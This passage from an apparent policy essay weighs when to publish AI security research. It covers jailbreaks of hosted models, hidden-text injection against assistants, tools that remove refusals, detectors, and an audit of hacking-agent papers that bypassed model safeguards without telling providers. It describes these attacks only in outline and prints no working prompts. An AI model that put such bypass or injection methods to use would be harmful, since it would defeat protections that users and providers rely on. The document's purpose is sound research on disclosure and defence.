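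Commey proposes a written record of this kind for releases of model weights. It would state the period it covers, each group's chance of getting the capability with and without a release, and the evidence for those figures. It would also list events that should reopen the decision, such as a large fall in running costs or a failure by defenders to deploy the protections they had promised. On costs, Commey cites UK AI Security Institute estimates that a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model may succeed less often.

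### Five cases

The same steps lead to different answers for different results.

| Result | What decides | What to publish, and when | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one hosted model | The provider can fix it for everyone | A private report now; a paper after the fix or a deadline | The flaw affects other providers' models |
| An attack that works across open-weight models | Whether the people running the models want a fix | If they do, a warning with a remedy; if not, the finding without an easy tool | An equally good tool is already public |
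| A detector of synthetic speech | Whether fraudsters can test recordings on it | The method and error rates now; the detector itself only to institutions that will run it | It stays accurate against people who have a copy |
| A measurement showing that a dangerous capability exists | Whether defenders already know | The result, soon after warning the developer; no prompts or transcripts | Anyone can already download the model |
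| A training insight that makes a dangerous capability cheaper | No remedy exists, and many attackers could not have found it | Nothing in public for now; a private warning about the lower cost | A comparable method becomes public, or the insight helps defenders as much |

If a jailbreak works on only one hosted model, the researcher should report it privately and publish after the fix or a deadline, so that the public can see how long the repair took. The 30 to 45 days that Anthropic plans to allow for software flaws is a reasonable first guess at a deadline. If the provider has blocked only the prompts in the report, the paper should leave out the method for making more. If the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, that company should get a report and time to fix it too. Widespread attacks would be a reason to publish a warning sooner, because secrecy would then protect few people.

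No single provider can fix an attack that works on many open-weight models. If the attack hijacks assistants built on those models, for example through hidden text in an email, the assistants' owners will want a fix, and only a public warning can reach them all. The researcher should give developers time to prepare a filter, publish the warning and the filter together, and hold back any working attack until later.

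If the attack removes refusals instead, a fix can protect only future models. The researcher should tell developers about the attack before they train those models, publish how badly the safeguards failed, and withhold any tool that automates the attack. Independent researchers working on defences could get the method on request. Free tools for removing refusals already exist, so releasing another would help attackers little unless it worked better, for instance by also defeating the newest defences.

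In the earlier example, a fraudster with a working copy of the synthetic-speech detector could almost always find a recording that passed. The detector catches 92% of clones, so if it runs only on the bank's own system and the bank allows three attempts, the fraudster's chance of getting a clone through is 22%. The developers should therefore give the detector to banks and telephone companies that can limit attempts, but publish how it works and how often it fails. Without the error rates, a bank might drop its call-backs and rely on a detector that misses about one clone in twelve. Before deciding, the developers could also give a copy to a team that tries to beat it as a fraudster would. If the detector still caught nearly everything, they could release it to everyone, including small firms with no other protection.

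Defenders usually learn more than attackers from a measurement of a dangerous capability, unless they knew about it already. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) mention the UK AI Security Institute's report that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A security manager could use that result to argue for replacing old systems sooner. An attacker learned that such an attack was possible but still had no access to the model. Researchers should tell the developer first and publish the score soon afterwards, with enough detail about the test for others to judge the result. If anyone can already download the model, attackers could act on the news the same day, so defenders may need a longer private warning.

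The training insight is the hardest case. Suppose it cuts the cost of training a model that can plan sophisticated cyberattacks from $20 million to $1 million. Many states could afford the training at either price, but many criminal groups could afford it only at the lower one. No patch can make the training expensive again, and a bank's security team would learn little from the method. The laboratory should keep the method secret for now and privately tell government agencies and major defenders how much cheaper the capability has become. They can prepare for more attackers without knowing how the method works. Announcing the saving publicly would be riskier, because other laboratories would learn that a shortcut exists.

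How long to wait depends on how general the insight is. If it makes all training cheaper, secrecy also does considerable harm to universities and small companies, and publishing would help people train models that find and repair flaws. The benefits outside security could then justify publication even if misuse increased. If the insight helps only with the dangerous capability, the laboratory loses little by withholding it. Either way, the laboratory should review the decision every few months, since open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones.

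### How researchers handle misuse in practice

Researchers who build hacking agents face this decision with every paper, and few explain how they made it. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced autonomous hacking agents. They found 35 of the papers through Scopus, a database of published research, and 19 preprints by tracing citations to two early papers. They scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it discussed misuse, reported new flaws to vendors or told defenders how to protect themselves. One researcher scored the papers, two language models repeated the scoring, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

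Thirty-one papers (57%) recognised that people could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) offered a concrete mitigation. A mitigation counted as concrete if the paper reported a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to the company concerned, restricted access to the agent, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Nearly all (91%) described precautions such as isolated test networks, which protected the experiment but would not stop a criminal who ran the agent elsewhere.

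Half of the papers gave readers something they could use directly. Twenty-one released code and another six printed offensive prompts. Four said they had withheld or restricted the code for security reasons, and 23 did not mention whether it was available. Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% discussed misuse, compared with 44% of the others, so recognising the danger did not by itself lead researchers to withhold material.

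The gap between recognition and mitigation depends partly on how mitigation is defined. Most of the agents used known attacks, for which general advice such as installing updates may be the right remedy. Counting such advice raises the share of papers with a mitigation to 33%. Some researchers may also have taken precautions without reporting them. The audit did not measure misuse, and releasing an agent that works no better than existing free tools may do little harm. But only four papers weighed the harms against the benefits and explained the decision to go ahead, so readers can seldom tell whether a release was reasonable.

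Nine papers (17%) described getting round a language model's safeguards, and none said the researchers had told the provider. Happe and Cito trace the practice back to the field's two early papers, one of which they wrote. The omission is harder to excuse, because reporting a bypass takes only an email and withholds nothing from readers.

Coordinated disclosure suits the agents themselves less well. As Happe and colleagues point out, someone who writes an exploit for one program can wait for that program's patch. A general-purpose agent can attack many programs, including some with undiscovered flaws, so its developers have no particular vendor to tell and no patch to wait for. Releasing such an agent is therefore closer to releasing a new capability. Its developers could publish how well it works and how to detect it, but share the code and prompts only with people who have a defensive use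 for them.

### What security conferences ask for

Conferences can make researchers address these questions because they can reject papers. In 2026, all six conferences that Happe and Cito compared reserved the right to reject papers that did not meet their ethics rules, though the rules ranged from a detailed guide to a sentence or two.

USENIX Security, a leading conference, required the most of authors, who had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and explain why they decided to publish. According to its guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes to leave a finished study unpublished. The template for ACM CCS, another leading conference, follows this policy and includes a warning that approval from an institution's ethics board is not always enough.

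USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), published in July for the 2027 conference, drops the compulsory ethics appendix. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and want to concentrate on new or substantial risks. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy still requires an ethics statement for 2027. It also tells researchers who submit new attack tools to discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm.

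| | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Required | Strongly encouraged | Required, though it can be "None" |
| Reporting new flaws | On discovery, unless the authors justify a delay | Points authors to the 2026 guidelines | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
| Code and data | Available at submission, or an explanation | Public on acceptance, or an explanation | Strongly encouraged |

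Open science rules push researchers towards release. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires researchers to share code and data or face immediate rejection. The calls for papers allow exceptions for material that attackers could use, and the 2026 call specifically mentions waiting until defences are in place. But researchers who want to withhold material have to argue for an exception, which takes more work than uploading the code.

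It is unclear how much the ethics rules change what researchers do. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. When USENIX Security first required ethics sections, for its 2025 conference, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The rejections got authors' attention, but several interviewees warned that too many rules would encourage researchers to merely comply, for example by having a language model write the section. Happe and Cito are similarly sceptical, because an author can satisfy most of the rules by describing a harm without reducing it. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and help for defenders.

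### Can authors judge their own results?

Authors seldom know how many criminals could use their work or how quickly defenders would respond. Nobody has measured even the six quantities on Commey's list for model weights. Authors also have careers to advance, so they may choose the estimates that let them publish.

A rough estimate is often good enough, though. In the earlier example of a flaw in a widely used device, the benefits of publishing equaled the harms when a remedy reached about 42% of devices in time. An author who knows that most of the devices update themselves doesn't need to know whether the share is 70% or 90%. For a flaw in one hosted model, reporting it privately before publishing is better under almost any plausible estimate.

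This reply does not work for the training insight. Two honest experts could differ tenfold about how many new attackers publishing it would create, and no existing data would settle the disagreement. Waiting with a fixed review date is sensible because the laboratory can reverse that decision, but choosing to wait under this uncertainty does not show that publishing would do more harm.

An obvious remedy for researchers' self-interest is to have someone else judge whether to publish. USENIX tells authors to consider how a person outside the project would judge it. Happe and colleagues suggest that review boards assess how a dangerous security tool might spread before it is published, much as biologists assess risky experiments. An ordinary university ethics board may lack the expertise. A board also has its own interests, since people will blame it for an attack but rarely for a defence that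 was never developed. Shapiro and Siegel found a similar fear of blame among security officials.

Conference review comes too late to be the only safeguard against releasing harmful results. USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy both let authors post a preprint while the paper is under review, so a rejection may not keep the result from attackers. Hantke and colleagues note that ethics committees can usually only advise a conference's organizers. Employers and funders can step in earlier, and Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* addresses its recommendations to research leaders as well as to individual researchers, conferences and journals. None of these safeguards binds someone who works alone and posts the result online.

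Companies' interests can also favour too much secrecy. Commey points out that a laboratory earns money from controlled access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard has an incentive to release it widely, especially if the harm from misuse falls on other people. An outside reviewer should therefore question a decision to withhold as closely as a decision to release.

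### One paper or a line of research

A paper that looks harmless on its own can still contribute to something dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider the family of models and methods a paper will lead to. Research on image generation, for example, later became useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The 2019 objection that GPT-2 was too hard to control for propaganda was also outdated within months, when Grover and CTRL could write text to fit details such as an article's title.

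A hacking agent can become more dangerous when the language model it uses improves, even if the agent itself doesn't change. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of one agent, cochise, rose 16- to 25-fold with a newer generation of language models. Yet only two of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit said that better models would also make their agents easier to abuse.

Judging papers one at a time works especially badly when an attack needs several results together. Suppose an attack needs four separate discoveries and would do $40 million of harm. The first three papers add no harm by themselves, so each passes review. Publishing the fourth would add the full $40 million, but by then any laboratory that has read the other three may be one step from the same discovery, so withholding the fourth may gain only a few months.

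Judging the whole line of research avoids this problem but creates another, because almost any work in AI could eventually lead to something harmful. Shevlane and Dafoe do not want people to treat AI as a single category either, since a lie detector and a robotic soldier raise different risks. A reasonable compromise is to look one or two steps ahead. Researchers who build an agent can run it with the strongest model available and ask what would happen if the next model were much better. Researchers who develop a method can ask what an attacker still lacks and whether anyone is close to supplying it.

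The people who fund and direct a whole line of research should make the decisions about it, because they can act before the first paper exists. But no funder controls every laboratory or country. When the missing pieces come from different fields, nobody may see the danger until the last one appears, and in that case the objection has no adequate reply.

### Who loses when researchers hold back

Caution can also keep useful knowledge from defenders who have little money. In April 2026 TIME reported that leading AI companies were increasingly restricting their most capable models. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) notes that this raises the question of who should govern access. Happe and colleagues add that American and Chinese companies make most of the widely used models, so defenders elsewhere depend on foreign companies for access.

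Export controls have already hindered defenders. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list of controlled items. The wording obstructed ordinary security work, such as sharing details of a flaw with a colleague abroad. After protests from researchers and companies, the United States declined to apply the rule as written, and the members narrowed it.

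The objection is strongest when the most capable attackers already have what a laboratory is withholding. For a hostile state with an equally good model, Commey shows that releasing the weights with safeguards is better than controlled access if

B + D − M > ρ · I

B is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, D the yearly harm that newly equipped defenders would prevent, and M the yearly harm from extra opportunistic misuse. I is the one-time cost of being unable to recall the weights, and ρ is the discount rate. Suppose B is $2 million, D $3 million, M $4 million, I $2 million and ρ 0.35. Then B + D − M is $1 million and ρI is $0.7 million, so release is better. If M were $4.5 million, control would be better, even though it takes nothing away from the state.

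Poorer defenders often need different research results from those attackers need. A small company needs the patch or the filter, but can do without the exploit. Researchers can publish such remedies for everyone and restrict the rest. Defenders of any size who need the restricted part should be able to apply for it and get a prompt answer.

Sometimes a small defender needs the dangerous detail itself. A hospital investigating a break-in may have to analyse the attacker's real commands, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to help. Commey suggests that providers approve some incident responders in advance for emergency access, or that such organisations keep a tested model on their own machines. Both measures require preparation before the attack, so they don't help a small organisation that did not know it was at risk. Researchers also cannot send a private warning to defenders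 nobody has identified. Publication is the only way to reach them, but it also reaches attackers.
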